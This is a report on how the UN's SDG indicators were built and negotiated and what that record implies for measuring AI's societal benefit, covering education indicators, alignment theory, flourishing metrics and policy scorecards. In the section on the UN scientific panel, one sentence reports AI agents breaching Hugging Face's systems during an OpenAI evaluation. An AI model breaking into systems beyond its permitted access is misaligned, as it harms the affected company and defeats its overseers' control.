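# What the Record of the Sustainable Development Indicators Implies for Measuring Whether AI Benefits Society

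## SDG indicators and the societal alignment of AI: the basic ideas

The Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) are 17 aims, including ending poverty, educating every child and protecting the oceans. All 193 member states of the United Nations adopted them in 2015 and committed to reaching them by 2030. The goals are divided into 169 narrower targets, and statisticians track progress toward these with more than 230 statistics called indicators. The indicator database has grown from about 330,000 records in 2016 to 3.2 million, according to the United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026).

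Whether artificial intelligence benefits society is a similar question. It involves many kinds of good and harm, people disagree about how much each matters, and the companies that hold much of the data have a stake in the answer. Various groups have proposed measures, but none has a record like that of the SDG indicators, which governments across the world have used for ten years, with the arguments, gaps and workarounds documented publicly. That record is the reason to look at the SDGs before building an equivalent for AI.

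### From a goal to a published figure

The first target under Goal 4, on education, shows how the SDG system works. The goal is broad, calling for "inclusive and equitable quality education" and lifelong learning for all. Target 4.1 narrows it to a promise that by 2030 every girl and boy will complete free primary and secondary schooling "leading to relevant and effective learning outcomes". Governments negotiated that wording, and the statisticians who chose the indicators could not change it.

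Nobody can count relevant and effective outcomes directly. An indicator is the statistic that stands in for them, and the main one here is indicator 4.1.1. The UNESCO Institute for Statistics, in its *SDG indicator metadata* (2022), defines it as the share of children and young people who reach at least a minimum proficiency level in reading and in mathematics, at each of three points: grade 2 or 3, the end of primary school, and the end of lower secondary school. The formula is a plain proportion,

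$$MPL_{t,n,s} = \frac{MP_{t,n,s}}{P_{t,n}}$$

where $MP_{t,n,s}$ is the number of children at stage $n$ in year $t$ who reach the minimum in subject $s$, and $P_{t,n}$ is the number of children at that stage. Most of the difficulty lies in the word "minimum". Experts agreed on a verbal definition only in September 2018, three years after governments had adopted the target. A child at the end of primary school, for instance, should be able to explain the main and secondary ideas in different kinds of text and connect them with personal experience.

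No single test covers the world's schoolchildren, so the Institute gathers results from international tests, regional tests, national assessments and some household surveys. One international test is PISA, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives to 15-year-olds. The OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026) reports that more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies took the latest round. Each test has its own scale, so the Institute has to pick the level on each one that matches the global minimum, and sometimes this is not the level that the test's organisers use. Even then, it warns, results are directly comparable only between countries that took the same test. It sends its figures to the countries for approval and leaves a blank where a country has no result.

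One of the indicator's three parts, the early-grade measure, faced deletion because too few countries supplied figures, as Devex reported in *The fight to save the SDG indicator for foundational learners*. The Institute then prepared to accept a wider range of existing tests, subject to conditions, according to Devex's *An SDG indicator on education is safe but the fight isn't over*. The early-grade measure still appears in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026).

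The Institute calculates a population-weighted world average from the country figures. In the latest average, 58% of children reach the minimum in reading at the end of primary school. Target 4.1 was for all children, but countries have since set national targets. If every country met its own, the share would be 63% in 2030, according to World Education Blog's *Benchmarking transforms a global goal into tangible national commitments* (2026).

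Broader summaries build on such averages. The United Nations grades the trend on the 139 of 169 targets for which it has enough data, and finds 36% of these on track or making moderate progress and 15% below their 2015 level. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network (SDSN), a research network whose index complements the official indicators, gives each country a single score from 0 to 100. According to its *Methodology* (2026), SDSN rescales every indicator to the same range, averages the indicators within each goal, and then averages the 17 goals.

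A country's overall SDG score can hide how well its pupils read. In 2019, 76% of pupils in Gabon and 5% in Burundi reached the minimum level in reading in primary school, according to the website Education Progress. *The SDG Index and Dashboards* (Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues, 2026) gives Gabon an overall score of 63.9 and Burundi 53.5. The gap in reading plays no direct part in that difference, because SDSN (2026) lists eight education indicators for its index, including enrolment, completion, literacy and PISA scores, but not indicator 4.1.1, which measures reading proficiency. This is probably because of missing data. According to the 2023 edition of SDSN's *The SDG Index and Dashboards*, its education dashboard did not track the quality of education because there was not enough data at the global level.

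The last link is the published report, and the wait for it can be long. The education chapter of the UN's 2026 report, the UN Statistics Division's *Quality education*, still uses world figures for reading and mathematics from 2019, because nobody has newer ones.

### Who does the work

Governments negotiated the goals and targets, and the UN Statistical Commission, the highest body in the international system of official statistics, oversees the indicators. According to the UN Statistics Division's *IAEG-SDGs*, the Commission set up the Inter-Agency and Expert Group on SDG Indicators (IAEG-SDGs) in March 2015 to select and maintain the indicators, and the General Assembly adopted the group's framework in July 2017. The group's members are member states, represented by their national statistical offices, and international agencies take part as observers. These offices produce their countries'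 official statistics and supply much of the data for the indicators. Each indicator also has a custodian agency, an international body that develops the method, compiles comparable figures, checks them with countries and writes up the results. The custodian for indicator 4.1.1 is the UNESCO Institute for Statistics.

Countries hold the leading seats because of how the earlier Millennium Development Goals were written and monitored. Those goals, which ran from 2000 to 2015, were eight aims with a deadline, and the United Nations' biography of the former official Mark Malloch Brown gives halving extreme poverty as the overarching one. In an interview summarised in CIVICUS's *Mark Malloch-Brown*, he described how he and a small group wrote them in the basement of the UN's New York office, so informally that they almost left out the environment. International agencies then led the monitoring.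 For the successor goals, governments wanted to be in charge of both the aims and the statistics. The group's own review, the IAEG-SDGs' *Lessons from a Decade of Sustainable Development Goal Monitoring* (2026), reports that this change strengthened the sense of national ownership but also caused early tensions between countries and international agencies, which eased as working arrangements became clearer. It recommends that any future system distinguish what "country-led" means for choosing an indicator from what it means for producing, checking or publishing the data. Country leadership also gave the countries being measured a large say in the measures.

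### Societal alignment

In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a system to pursue the goals that people want it to pursue. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) ask which people this means. A system has direct alignment if its goals are consistent with its operator's, regardless of how it affects anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. The two differ because of what economists call externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and are not compensated.

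In a thought experiment by Korinek and Balwit, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network. The model succeeds, but political polarisation rises sharply. In one version, Mark is satisfied and carries on. His users presumably like their feed enough to keep scrolling, but part of the harm falls on people who never opened the app and live in the same, more divided country. In the other version, Mark is dismayed by the result, so the model has failed him too, because he left something he cared about out of its objective. The harm to everyone else is the same in both versions, which is a good reason to measure it separately from whether the operator is satisfied. The example is hypothetical and is not evidence that recommendation models polarise anyone.

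An AI system can be socially aligned even if some people lose from it. On this account, a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may well be worth having, provided society would choose that balance. But it is hard to find out what society would choose. Economists often use a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's wellbeing into one number. A utilitarian rule adds up people's utilities, $W = \sum_i u_i$, while a Rawlsian rule looks only at the worst-off person, $W = \min_i u_i$. A tutoring program that helped most pupils but set the weakest back could raise the utilitarian number and lower the Rawlsian one. Voting doesn't solve the problem in general either, because Kenneth Arrow proved that no method short of dictatorship will always turn individual rankings into a complete and rational ranking for the group.

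So Korinek and Balwit accept an incomplete ranking. People may agree that A is better than both B and C but never agree on how B and C compare. In their formal definition, a system is socially aligned if its choices respect the rankings that people broadly share. They expect people to share fewer rankings as the group grows from a town to a country to humanity. They also warn that a well-meaning operator who mistakes what society wants becomes, in effect, a dictator. This warning is quite relevant to a company that writes its own definition of "benefit".

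For measurement, societal alignment is the degree to which deployed AI systems serve the interests of society and not only those of their operators or users. The definition specifies deployed systems because a measure has to start from what happens to people once a system is in use, whereas Korinek and Balwit define their terms by the goals a system pursues and the choices it makes.

### Constructs and proxies

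Suppose a ministry wants to know whether its children can read, and counts how many finish primary school. School completion is a proxy, an easily recorded quantity that the ministry hopes will rise and fall with reading ability. Construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to represent. It comes in degrees and depends on what the measure is used for. School completion, for example, is a good measure of whether children stay in school.

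The completion rate looks much weaker as a measure of learning. Between 2015 and 2024, the share of children completing primary school rose from 85% to 88% worldwide, and lower secondary completion rose from 75% to 78%. The UN Statistics Division reports that between 2012 and 2022, the share of students with minimum proficiency in reading fell from 59% to 47% in the 57 countries with comparable data. Comparing the two series is not a clean test because they cover different countries and years. Still, a government that tracked only completion could have believed that schooling was going well while its pupils' reading got worse.

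Indicator 4.1.1 is closer to the concept, and it is a proxy all the same. Almost all the information on learning comes from tests in schools, as the UNESCO Institute for Statistics acknowledges, so children who have dropped out mostly go uncounted. A country could in principle raise its score by losing its weakest pupils. (The general tendency of a measure to go bad once people are rewarded for it has the name Goodhart's law.)

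The tempting proxies for AI's benefit to society are measures that companies already collect, such as numbers of users, hours of use and satisfaction ratings. Mark's engagement figure is one of these. It may indicate whether users like the product, though even that is uncertain, since people can spend hours on things they regret. It contains no information about people outside the app, who were the reason for asking about society and not only about users.

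### Why the SDGs are a precedent, and where the comparison strains

The SDGs are close to a working example of the partial agreement that Korinek and Balwit describe. Governments with very different politics agreed on 17 goals, but not on how much of one goal was worth giving up for another, and there is no natural unit for measuring both a literate child and a protected reef. When SDSN consulted experts over several rounds about whether some goals should count for more than others, it found no consensus and gave every goal the same weight, which the SDSN methodology calls a normative assumption. Anyone who wants to weigh cheaper medical advice against lost jobs or a loss of privacy will face the same problem, and will have to make a similar assumption or decline to combine them into a single total.

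Self-reporting is the other strong similarity. National statistical offices produce much of the raw data, governments approve the figures that custodian agencies publish about them, and governments write their own progress reports to the UN, called Voluntary National Reviews. AI developers are in a similar position, since they know the most about how people use their products and have the most to lose from unfavorable figures.

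The SDG system was made for states, but AI developers are firms. A state has a fixed territory, a population and a statistical office whose job is to publish data. A firm has none of these, and its users may live in a hundred countries and use three competing products on the same day. It is unclear which custodian agency would be responsible for such a firm, or which government would need to approve its figures.

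The SDG indicators can also be slow to update. The newest world figures for reading and mathematics date from 2019, so they predate children's use of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. A lag of seven years is tolerable, if unfortunate, for school systems because they change slowly, but AI changes so quickly that a measure with the same lag would describe products that no longer exist.

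The most important difference between the SDG indicators and a measure of whether AI benefits society is probably that the measure has to identify causes, since to say that AI benefits society is to say that it causes some improvement. Indicator 4.1.1, for example, records how many children can read, but not why. The OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that average reading scores in OECD countries are 28 points lower than a decade earlier, where 20 points is roughly a year of learning. This is useful as an SDG statistic because it gives the direction and size of the change. By itself, it is very weak evidence about AI, because reading was already declining before 2018, as the UN Statistics Division notes, and a pandemic closed schools in the middle of the decade. To say that AI helped or harmed these pupils, someone would need to estimate the counterfactual,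 which is how well they would have read without it.

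## Measures proposed for judging whether AI benefits society

Most measures proposed for judging whether AI benefits society record events that come before any benefit, such as a project starting or a model giving a good answer, without measuring whether anyone's life improved as a result.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, describes a sequence that is useful for sorting these measures. It runs from the technology to access, adoption (when people build it into their work), diffusion across firms and countries, and finally economic outcomes such as productivity and jobs. To cover social benefit, the sequence must also include health, learning, friendship and whatever else makes a life go well. Suppose a school system buys an AI reading tutor, gives every pupil a login, and has teachers use it twice a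 week. An official with only the login and usage figures could report success in access and adoption without knowing whether the pupils read better.

### Mapping AI onto the SDGs

The simplest approach is to treat the SDGs as a list of what society wants and identify which items AI could affect. In 2020 a group of experts reviewed the 169 targets and concluded that AI could help with 134 and hinder 59. These figures add up to 193, so at least 24 targets must be on both lists. AI could help a city waste less electricity, for example, while the data centres that run it use more. But the count gives a target on which AI might help a few thousand people the same weight as one on which it might help a billion. The experts were also working well before ChatGPT, so their list is now mostly of historical interest.

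The figure of 134 has been cited more widely than the figure of 59. *AI in Action* (Gosselink, Brandt and colleagues, 2024), a research brief from Google, cites the 134 in its introduction but not the 59. Working with research partners that included McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group, the team identified more than 600 existing uses of AI that support the SDGs, all in the social sector. The brief describes this as a 300% increase since 2018. Health has the most uses, at 125, which the brief gives as 23% of all documented uses. That would make the total about 540, so the figure of more than 600 is probably imprecise.

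Gosselink and colleagues also write that AI is "driving progress towards all 17 SDGs". Their supporting table lists ways that AI "could help", such as monitoring soil to raise crop yields and using satellite images to detect illegal fishing. Use cases like these are evidence that somebody built a tool, and perhaps that somebody uses it, but not that an SDG indicator changed.

Counts of projects are better at showing where effort goes than what it achieves, but they are still useful for showing where effort and priorities don't match. In 2025 Aspen Digital, the technology arm of the Aspen Institute, an American think tank, analysed a database of 13,592 AI projects related to the SDGs. Industry and infrastructure accounted for 36% of them, health for around 25% and hunger for only 3.6%. Yet hunger ranked as the public's top priority among the goals, based partly on a poll of 20,000 adults in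 28 countries, and it is one of the goals furthest behind schedule.

Aspen Digital also cites a 2024 UN survey of more than 120 experts from 38 countries. Most saw no major progress on the SDGs from AI and expected none soon, and 42% of those from poorer countries did not expect it ever to have an impact. The respondents had seen only the AI of 2024, which was far weaker than today's, so their forecasts reflect opinion at the time more than what AI can do.

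A project count is also likely to look encouraging whatever AI's overall effect is. Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill (2026) reviewed 1,291 studies in *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being*. Among the environmental studies, 92% of those about a specific application, such as a smart electricity grid, were positive about AI, compared with 53% of those about wider effects, such as people consuming more of something once it becomes cheaper. A database of AI projects for the SDGs consists of specific applications, which their developers mostly built to do good.

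### Turning SDG indicators into metrics for AI

Aspen Digital's *Making the Most of the Global Digital Compact* (2025) proposes a more ambitious approach, which is to turn the SDG indicators themselves into metrics for AI. The General Assembly's scientific panel, created six months later, would do this with the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, universities and civil society groups. The panel would meet at least quarterly and publish regular updates so that the public could hold developers to account.

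The plan would produce a set of benchmarks and a record of how AI adoption affects the SDGs in different places and industries. Benchmarks are standard tests that developers use to compare models, often while still building them. Only the record resembles the SDG indicators. An indicator on hunger measures how many people are hungry, about 733 million in 2023, whereas a benchmark on hunger would measure a model's performance, perhaps at predicting crop failures. A model could score perfectly on that benchmark in a year when a war drove up food prices and hunger rose.

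Since then Aspen Digital has worked on the benchmarks. It argues that researchers who do well on a popular benchmark find it easier to publish and win grants, so a benchmark about food should draw research toward food. To choose a field, it gave high scores to goals that were off track and that published evidence suggested AI could help with. Health, where Google had found the most uses, scored low because the world was already doing relatively well on it. The two rankings differ because Google counted uses, while Aspen Digital was trying to estimate unmet need.

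Aspen Digital chose food security as the subject of its benchmarks. It planned to survey experts in the field, decide with them and AI researchers what the benchmarks should test, and then hold a public contest to build them. The benchmarks did not yet exist when it described this plan in 2025.

The UN panel has not yet taken up the proposal. Its preliminary report, published in July 2026, organizes its findings into seven domains, such as economic implications and child safety, rather than by the 17 goals. In September the panel released a brief, announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on AI agents that had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation at OpenAI. A second brief, in November, covered the different ways countries can build the capacity to use AI, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models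 not only route to AI capacity* (2026). The panel plans further briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and governance, but its list of next steps does not mention metrics based on the SDGs. Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

The panel's mandate may explain this. The panel must assess evidence without prescribing policy, and choosing the indicators that define a good outcome comes close to prescribing it. The panel also has no targets to start from, because governments have not agreed on goals for AI comparable to the SDGs.

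The UN panel acknowledges that little can be measured at present. It describes the existing evidence on flourishing and autonomy as "snapshots", such as engagement figures, documented harms and case studies, which don't show how effects build up over time. It also considers the link between individual use of AI and its effects on society as a whole poorly understood.

### Measuring how people's lives are going

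*Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) proposes judging AI by whether it improves human flourishing, a state in which all aspects of a person's life, and the surroundings they live in, are good. Ruan and Teubner work at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, and Bremen works at WTW, a company that advises employers.

Ruan and colleagues build on Tyler VanderWeele's survey method, which asks people about six areas of their lives: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Studies across many countries have found that people in nearly every culture value these. But surveys are slow and expensive, and companies are adopting AI quickly, so the researchers pair survey answers with records that institutions already keep. They also widen the scope from individuals to organisations, communities and the planet. Their six dimensions differ slightly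 from VanderWeele's, and the examples below are a small selection of the measures they suggest.

| Dimension | What a survey could ask about | What other data could show |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Pain, sleep quality | Sickness absence, injuries at work |
| Emotional | Life satisfaction, stress | Waiting times for mental health care |
| Financial | Worry about normal expenses | Debt, savings, unemployment |
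| Relational | Loneliness, trust in others | Volunteering, membership of community groups |
| Spiritual | Meaning, purpose, hope | Participation in religious or contemplative practices |
| Planetary | Perceived quality of the environment | Emissions, biodiversity, air quality |

Besides speed, another reason to combine the two kinds of data is that data on how people spend their time could pick up changes they have not noticed or have stopped minding. For example, a person's answers about loneliness might stay the same over a year in which she spent fewer hours with the people she loves and had fewer friends to call when she was ill.

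Records can also mislead. More people may use a support service because more are struggling or because help has become easier to get. Sickness absence figures are similarly ambiguous. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend interpreting such figures in context. That is sensible, but it takes time and probably requires asking people how they are, so records lose some of the speed that made them attractive.

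Return on Flourishing, a proposed measure for judging a particular AI system, compares the improvement in flourishing the system causes with the resources used. In an imaginary example, a service company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but the workers lose autonomy, financial security and a sense of meaning in their work. This might count as a success in an ordinary business review, but the proposed rules would require the company to redesign the scheme, perhaps by guaranteeing retraining or involving workers in planning, because gains in output cannot excuse serious losses in workers' flourishing.

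Nobody has yet tried the framework in the field, as the paper proposing it acknowledges. The paper also says that the weights for the different dimensions have not been calibrated and that the measure is not ready to serve as a goal for AI systems to pursue on their own. It calls for pilots in businesses, starting with those that are already changing jobs and tasks substantially. This is a reasonable place to begin, but a company can survey its employees more easily than it can trace effects on people elsewhere, and a measure of benefit to society needs both.

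Such pilots have little existing research to draw on. The review by Luna Carmeno and colleagues included 768 studies of human well-being, of which 54% were conceptual, with no new data, and only 28% were quantitative. Few studies of any kind looked at subjective well-being, meaning how people feel about their own lives. The main search ended in December 2024, so the review will have missed some recent trials.

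### Grading a model's answers

Testing a model is much quicker than surveying a population. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores models' responses on seven dimensions, including relationships, meaning, character, health, financial stability and faith. The overall score combines these so that a strong result on one doesn't hide a weak result on another. Ruan and colleagues report that the first evaluation covered 28 models, which did worst on faith and spirituality, character and virtue, and meaning and purpose.

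Even so, this benchmark tests responses, not their effects on people. If a user says she has been lonely since moving to a new city, one model might suggest a local choir and another might offer to keep her company whenever she likes. A grader who cared about relationships might well prefer the first answer, but the score would not depend on whether anyone joined a choir, because the user in a benchmark question is hypothetical.

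The score can also miss the effects of repeated use. The UN panel finds that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as human company does, but that systems designed for engagement can encourage overreliance. Each reply might be kind and sensible while the habit reduces the time a user spends with other people. For reasons like this, the panel argues that evaluators should assess the whole deployed system, including its users, not just the model.

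*Deciding How to Respond* (Fourie, 2025) cites an analysis by Griffin and Jacobs of just over 100 AI safety evaluations, which found that no single evaluation could reliably show a system's effect on society. They give the example of misinformation. A test can measure how often a model's statements are true, and a study can follow individual users, but the harm may lie in shifts in public opinion and their political consequences.

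A low score on a flourishing benchmark is probably more informative than a high one. If a model gives cruel or reckless advice in a test, it will probably give similar advice to some real users, so its developer has good reason to fix it before release. A high score removes that worry, but it doesn't measure how people use the model, how much they use it, or what they would otherwise have done with the time.

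### Scoring policies and institutions

Some measures cover the rules and institutions around AI systems rather than the systems themselves. They rest on the reasonable assumption that AI is more likely to serve the public where someone competent is responsible for it.

*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a scorecard designed for seven countries and the European Union. An assessor collects a government's official laws, strategies and guidance on AI, scores them on an ordered scale for each criterion, and cites the provision that supports each score. The criteria include whether the documents address serious risks, whether the responsible institutions can carry out the policies, and what protection people have when an AI system affects them. Benefit to the public is a separate part of the assessment.

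The scorecard gives a country no extra marks for having more computing power or a larger economy. It also separates legal force from content, since a binding duty and a voluntary recommendation can describe the same conduct. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025, for example, relies on guidance and public disclosure and has no penalties for private companies.

Outsiders can check such a scorecard because the documents are public, and a government that disputes its mark can point to the clause the assessor overlooked. However, a country could score well with an excellent law and no inspectors to enforce it. Prabhakar and colleagues accept this limitation. They assess what policies provide on paper and do not estimate how well governments enforce them or how they affect people.

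This gap extends beyond their scorecard. The UN panel counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, including legislation, codes of ethics and technical standards, and finds that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Some have no measurement tools, and others measure only inputs. Measures of national AI capacity have the same weakness because they typically count investments, training programs and institutions. The panel's November brief, as summarized in the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, similarly treats counts of computing power, models and trained people as incomplete, because a system that works well in English may work badly, and less safely, in a language with little training data.

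International AI rankings have an even narrower focus than the strategies of the governments they rank. Sioumalas-Christodoulou and Tympas, as described by Fourie, compared 43 national AI strategies with the main global indices and found that social impact was a more common subject in the strategies. A government that wants to climb the rankings therefore has some reason to neglect the social aims in its own strategy.

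### Counting use and economic effects

Usage figures reflect real-world use, which benchmarks and policy documents do not. The UN panel reports that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and that over 3 million researchers use the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind. Two years earlier, Gosselink and colleagues reported that the AlphaFold database had more than 1.8 million users. The two counts may not cover the same people, but use has clearly grown. This is decent evidence that biologists find the tool useful, but it doesn't show how many patients are better off because of it, which is much harder to measure.

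Chatbots are harder to assess because people use them for so many things. About one in four conversations with them reportedly concerns health or wellness, but that figure doesn't measure whether the advice helps people or keeps them from seeing a doctor when they need one.

AI companies hold most of the data on how people use their products. They can publish summaries that protect users' privacy, but the panel notes that they have no common standard for doing so. One company might classify a conversation about insomnia as health and another as lifestyle, and an outsider comparing their reports would not know. Use is even harder to track when people download models and run them on their own machines, since the developer may never learn about it. Adding up the companies' figures would therefore leave out an unknown amount of use.

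Studies of well-defined tasks in writing, coding and consulting have found gains in speed and quality from using AI. The panel says that researchers cannot yet tell whether these gains will raise productivity across whole economies. This is partly because they are better at measuring savings on existing tasks than the value of new goods and services, which could lead them to underestimate AI's benefits.

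The evidence on jobs differs by country. In the United States, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes this as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers, so some of the difference could come from which workers each study counted.

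Occasionally the evidence includes effects on people's lives. In India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, and the panel reports that this saved thousands of patients from losing their sight. The number of people screened measures usage, while the number who kept their sight as a result measures an outcome. The screening saved patients' sight because a network of clinics already existed to treat the people whose scans showed a problem. Without such clinics, a program could screen as many people and save almost nobody's sight.

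### The measures on the path from inputs to outcomes

The table places each kind of measure at the latest point on the path that it observes directly.

| Measure | What goes in | What comes out | Place on the path | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert mapping onto SDG targets | Published evidence and expert judgement | Number of targets AI could help or hinder | Before inputs: possible effects only | One global study in 2020 |
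| Counts of AI projects for the SDGs | Lists of projects and use cases | Totals for each goal | Inputs, with some evidence of use | Google's 600 uses; a database of 13,592 projects |
| Policy scorecards | Laws, strategies and guidance | Scores for what policies provide on paper | Inputs: the rules around AI | A framework for seven countries and the EU |
| Benchmarks based on the SDGs | A model's performance on test tasks | A capability score | Inputs: what the technology can do | Aspen Digital's plan for food security |
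| Flourishing AI Benchmark | A model's responses | Scores on seven dimensions | Inputs: how the technology responds | 28 models |
| Company usage figures | Records of users and conversations | Numbers of users and shares by topic | Use | Common, but without a shared standard |
| Economic measures | Data on tasks, jobs and wages | Changes in productivity and employment | Economic outcomes | Many studies, with no clear result for whole economies |
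| Flourishing measures | Surveys and institutional records | Changes on six dimensions | Outcomes in people's lives | No field trial of the AI framework |

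## How the SDG indicators were negotiated

Governments agreed on the SDGs before anyone had agreed on how to measure them. Diplomats negotiated the goals and targets between 2012 and 2015, and a group of statisticians then had about nine months to find indicators for targets whose wording they could not change.

### Setting the targets

After a UN conference on sustainable development in Rio de Janeiro in 2012, governments formed an Open Working Group to propose the new goals. It held 13 sessions between January 2013 and September 2014, and statisticians tried to influence it throughout. In 2013 the UN Statistical Commission created a group of national statisticians, which gave the negotiators 29 notes on the strengths of official statistics and the gaps in them. Chief statisticians met the negotiators informally that December. In June 2014 the group sent the negotiators a list of possible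 indicators for the draft targets, with an assessment of whether the data existed.

The negotiators were free to ignore the statisticians' advice. In its 2026 review, the IAEG-SDGs describes the statisticians' involvement as often voluntary or ad hoc, in response to requests at short notice. The statisticians had asked for targets with numbers and deadlines wherever possible, but only about 30% of the final targets specify a level to reach.

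By the last round of talks, which began in January 2015, negotiators understood that the targets would not change in substance. Each target was part of a larger bargain, and reopening one could have unsettled the rest. The statisticians agreed that defining the goals was not their job.

In December 2014 the diplomats leading the talks asked for a first, provisional list of indicators by March. Experts from international agencies proposed 304, and statistical offices in 70 countries graded each one from A to C for feasibility, suitability and relevance to its target, so grades ran from AAA to CCC. Governments worried that such a quick exercise would limit the technical work that followed.

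### Nine months to find the indicators

The Statistical Commission gave the IAEG-SDGs, a group of 27 national statistical offices, until March 2016 to deliver a complete framework. The group first met in June 2015, so it had nine months. The Commission also wanted a small framework. The group began by aiming for one indicator per target and ended up with about 230 indicators. MacFeely (2020), in *Measuring the Sustainable Development Goal Indicators*, estimates that measuring the targets properly would probably take closer to 500.

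Between August and December 2015 the group held three open consultations and received more than 12,000 comments from over 400 organisations. It also had to make its indicators consistent with other international agreements, including the Paris Agreement on climate change, sometimes before anyone had decided how to measure progress on those agreements.

In March 2016 the Statistical Commission accepted the group's list "as a practical starting point". According to *Upcoming session of the UN Statistical Commission* (2016), by the disability charity CBM, the Commission had made a decision but had not adopted the framework. More than 80 member states expressed dissatisfaction with the list, according to Adams, Bissio and Judd's *Measuring Accountability*, a critical account published by the civil society network Social Watch. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, and China insisted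 that indicators should not reinterpret the targets. India objected to opinion surveys, which it considered too subjective and easy to misuse.

After another year of refinement, the Commission adopted the framework in March 2017 and the General Assembly endorsed it that July, about two years after the group's first meeting.

### Where politics entered

The choice of indicators was formally a technical matter for statisticians, but the IAEG-SDGs acknowledges that some governments instructed their representatives in the group to oppose indicators they considered politically sensitive. Some agencies also lobbied national ministries to support indicators that the group doubted on methodological grounds. A place on the list would bring an agency's subject to the attention of every government. According to the review, this pressure eased as people got used to working together, but it doesn't name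 the governments, agencies or indicators involved, so it is hard to tell how many choices the pressure changed.

One SDG target commits countries to respect each other's freedom to set their own policies against poverty. Developing countries proposed an indicator that would count the constraints that aid, loan, trade and investment agreements place on them. Adams and colleagues report that the revised indicator left out these constraints and instead measures how far aid providers use the recipient country's own planning tools and frameworks for tracking results. The revised indicator is much more comfortable for the countries that write the loan agreements, but this does not prove that they demanded the change. There was also a technical case against the original, because somebody would have had to decide which clauses in a trade agreement count as constraints.

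Civil society groups, academics and businesses could attend as observers, but at early meetings they had to prepare joint statements and deliver them at the end of each session. They could not express disagreement with one another or respond to what a member had just said. Many had expected better because the diplomats' negotiations had been more open.

Civil society groups still won some important arguments. They helped to get indicator 16.1.2, which counts deaths in armed conflict, into the framework, though a government at war has obvious reasons not to want this count. Statisticians have since developed an international method for it. The IAEG-SDGs also credits these groups with directing more attention to human rights and marginalised people.

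The longest-running conflict was over the promise that countries would lead. National offices wanted to approve any figure published about their country and to know when an agency had modelled it. Agencies wanted figures that were comparable across countries, which often means adjusting what a country has reported. For a time there was no procedure for settling these disputes, and some stopped publication altogether. At the March 2017 session, Iran argued that national statistical offices should be the only source of statistics, according to *UN Statistical Commission Recommends SDG Indicator Framework for ECOSOC Adoption*, a report by IISD, a think tank that covers UN meetings. Other countries said that the indicators should not conflict with national culture and legislation.

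MacFeely, who worked for a UN agency at the time, thinks the countries were partly right. A national office can combine its own figures into a consistent picture, and its staff are understandably annoyed to find numbers they don't recognise in an international database. But he cites corruption as a case where outside data may be better, because a government's own figures on bribery may be missing or untrustworthy.

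### The tier system

Many of the indicators on the 2016 list had no agreed method. The group neither dropped them nor pretended that they were ready. Instead it sorted every indicator into one of three tiers:

- **Tier III:** no internationally established method exists yet, but somebody is developing or testing one, or will do so.
- **Tier II:** the concept is clear and a method exists, but countries do not regularly produce the data.
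- **Tier I:** the concept is clear, a method exists, and countries regularly produce the data. They must cover at least 50% of countries, and 50% of the population, in every region where the indicator is relevant.

A few indicators have components in different tiers. The totals have changed a great deal since the Commission adopted the framework.

| Date | Tier I | Tier II | Tier III | Mixed | Total |
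|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, 2017 | 83 | 59 | 83 | 5 | 230 |
| September 2019 | 104 | 89 | 33 | 6 | 232 |
| December 2020 | 130 | 97 | 0 | 4 | 231 |
| November 2025 | 165 | 61 | 0 | 8 | 234 |

One indicator that moved up a tier was 10.7.2, on migration policy. Its custodians, the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs and the International Organization for Migration, held 11 consultations with almost 300 participants between 2016 and 2018, and decided to use an existing UN survey in which governments answer questions about their own policies. They then sent a pilot survey to 30 countries, and ten responded. In November 2018 the group accepted the method and moved the indicator from Tier III to Tier II. Reaching Tier I would require regular data from at least half the countries in each region.

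Progress was slower for other indicators, so the group required custodians to supply a tested method in time for its 2020 review or lose the indicator. Most did, but the World Tourism Organization, which had spent 25 years trying to measure sustainable tourism, did not supply one for its indicator, the share of tourism jobs that are in sustainable tourism.

The group considered replacing this with two simpler figures, the number of people who work in tourism and the energy that tourism uses. It rejected the energy figure because that had no agreed method either, and the jobs figure because it would closely track one already on the list, tourism's share of GDP. That left only the GDP figure for the target, which does not measure sustainability. Caribbean countries, some of which depend heavily on tourism, threatened to withhold approval of the whole package but reluctantly gave way.

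Tier III was empty by March 2020 because custodians had developed methods for some indicators and the group had deleted others that still lacked one. This was fast for international statistics, where agreeing on a single method can take many years. But an indicator leaves Tier III when experts agree on how to measure it, even if hardly any country has measured it. In 2019, when only 33 indicators remained in Tier III, MacFeely cited an estimate by World Bank researchers that just 19% of the data the framework required were available.

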